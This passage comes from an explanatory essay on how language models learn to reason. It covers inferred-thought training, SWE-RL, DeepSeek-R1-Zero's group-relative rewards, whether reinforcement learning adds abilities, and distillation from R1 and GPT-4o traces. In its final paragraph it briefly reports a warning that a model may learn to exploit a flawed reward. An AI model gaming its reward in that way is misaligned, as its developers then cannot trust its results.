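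They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of training, about 8 billion tokens. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| The 480 million tokens, rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

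Training TinyLlama on the inferred thoughts helped more than training it on 16 times as much raw text. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's mathematical knowledge, which is far greater than TinyLlama's. But that knowledge can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reasoning for the rewritten pages, and those helped less.

Ruan and colleagues then largely removed the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts for a starting set of 240 million tokens, and TinyLlama wrote its own for another 1.92 billion. For each piece of text, TinyLlama proposed four thoughts, and the researchers chose among them at random in proportion to a weight:

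weight = *p*(thought and text) / *q*(thought, given the text)

The top of the fraction is large when a thought is plausible and makes the text that follows it easy to predict. Dividing by the bottom corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. Suppose one thought has *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.1, and another has *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.5. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.06, so if these were the only two, the method would choose the first about 77% of the time. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds.

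The method finds a plausible explanation, which may not be what the author was thinking. In the shop's program, a well-informed model could reconstruct the reason for the key because it follows from how payments work, but no model could infer from the code that customers complained about ten attempts. The premise that the thought is lost therefore holds for facts about a particular project, but much less for reasons that anyone who knows the subject could work out.

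Some of those project facts are preserved in a program's change history. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request and often comes with a bug report and a discussion. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collected about 11 million accepted pull requests and selected ones that fixed reported bugs. It gave Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 each bug report and the relevant files, and had the model reason in writing before proposing a fix.

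The model lost a point if its answer had the wrong format. Otherwise it earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how closely its change resembled the one the programmers had accepted. Nobody gave it any reasoning to imitate. After this training, it fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using tests to help choose each fix from 500 candidates. It also improved at mathematics and general language tasks, which were not part of this training. A second copy of Llama, trained on model-written solutions made from the same pull requests, got worse on average at tasks other than bug fixing.

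Wei, Duchenne and colleagues describe their method as recovering the developers' reasoning, but the reward measured only how closely the model's code matched the developers' code. The model may have reached the same change by a different route, and a correct fix that looked different would have earned a lower reward. The experiment does show that a record of problems and solutions can train a model to reason usefully, even if the record leaves out the reasoning that led from one to the other.

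### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of whether people have to supply the traces is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it using only reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to predict text. They prompted it to reason between two tags and then answer.

R1-Zero's training used two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the tags, although people often say that it rewarded only correct answers. Programs checked the answers to math problems and ran tests on code. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

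For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers use the tags properly and four are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

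R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began writing "wait" much more often. Accuracy and length jumped again when the researchers doubled the limit on each answer to 65,536 tokens. The long reasoning can't be just a habit copied from people, because the model wrote more as it learned what produced right answers.

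Those traces were often hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. To make the traces of the released model, R1, easier to follow, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If that language was English, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9.

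The researchers report that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The conversational examples appear to have lowered it more at first. After training on them, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. The researchers attribute the lower score to having too few examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. R1 had more stages of training than R1-Zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much readable language lowered performance, but the further training evidently made up for the loss.

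R1-Zero still learned from a great deal of human reasoning. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which according to Guo and colleagues included a lot of mathematics and code with written reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't require prepared reasoning traces, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to reason without any written reasoning in its training data.

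### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that learns only from its own successes must already succeed sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them more consistent. They gave base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

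The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark in the study. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and that training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

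Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K questions that a base model rarely got right, it had written at least one valid solution to 24. They conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning traces let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

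*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a paper from June 2026, takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A curriculum might help because, under the formula used to train R1-Zero, a problem that the model always fails provides no signal. Practice on easier problems may bring it within reach. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and expect longer training, better exploration and practice over many turns to do more.

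It is also unclear what counts as a new ability. Given enough attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only numbers of attempts that a researcher could realistically run. But on long problems, a model that becomes more consistent can go from almost never finding a solution to finding it often. If a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. In practice, the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before, though one could also call this sharpening an old ability.

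Either outcome is a problem for the argument about scraped code. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, models can get them without human traces. If it only strengthens existing ones, the base model must have acquired them by predicting web pages and books, most of which are finished work. A defender can reply that this material includes worked solutions and explanations, so neither outcome shows that source code alone would have been enough.

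### Copying another model's traces

Once one model can reason well, developers can train others on its reasoning traces, a process called distillation. The student might learn to reason or only to sound like a model that reasons. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to distinguish these two possibilities.

They trained three models on about 18,000 traces from R1. They trained other copies on traces from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but had instructions to imitate the style of one. It had to restate the problem, explore approaches, check its results and use phrases such as "Wait" and "What if". Both sets included only traces that reached the right answer. For a third set, the researchers altered the GPT-4o traces to end in wrong answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, was:

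| Material for the extra training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o's traces in the same style | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o's traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |

The imitations worked nearly as well as R1's traces, especially for the two smaller models. Even traces with wrong answers were better than no traces. The experiment doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's title that style matters more than substance, because the GPT-4o traces contained correct reasoning as well as the right phrases, and those with wrong answers were mostly correct until near the end. Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

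The two smaller models also scored 14 to 16 points lower with wrong-answer traces than with correct traces in the same style. Some of what the paper calls style is also a method of working. A model that has learned to write "Let me double-check" will usually go on to check something, and the check itself can catch a mistake. A cleaner test would keep the phrases but remove the relevant reasoning, as the experiments with traces from other problems did. Those traces helped in mazes but not in mathematics.

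For the argument about scraped code, the distillation results confirm that reasoning traces are very good training material, since training on answers alone raised scores by only two to four points. But other models wrote these traces, so people don't have to.

### Coding agents in 2026

It is harder now than in early 2025 to argue that AI programming amounts to copying patterns. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified then, and Guo and colleagues had given it little reinforcement learning on software because each attempt took so long to evaluate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro now fixes about 81%, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a work week. A model that applied patterns where they didn't fit would be unlikely to finish such tasks, because each change affects the next.

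Agents can also run programs, which gives them information that isn't in scraped code. An agent that left the key out of the shop's program could test it with a bank that responds late, see two charges and put the key back. It would then know why the line matters without having read the original programmer's thoughts. If developers reward the agent for passing such tests, later versions can learn from the results.

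This works best when mistakes show up quickly. Benchmarks mostly check whether software works, but the argument about missing thoughts also covers whether its design suits the project and whether other programmers will be able to change it in two years. Models are also far less reliable at ordinary work than on benchmarks, as OpenAI's figures for its own staff showed.

Guo and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning remains difficult where no program can reliably judge the result, because a model may learn to exploit a flawed reward. The quality of a large design is hard for a program to judge, so records of programmers weighing one design against another may be more useful for teaching design than for teaching bug fixing.
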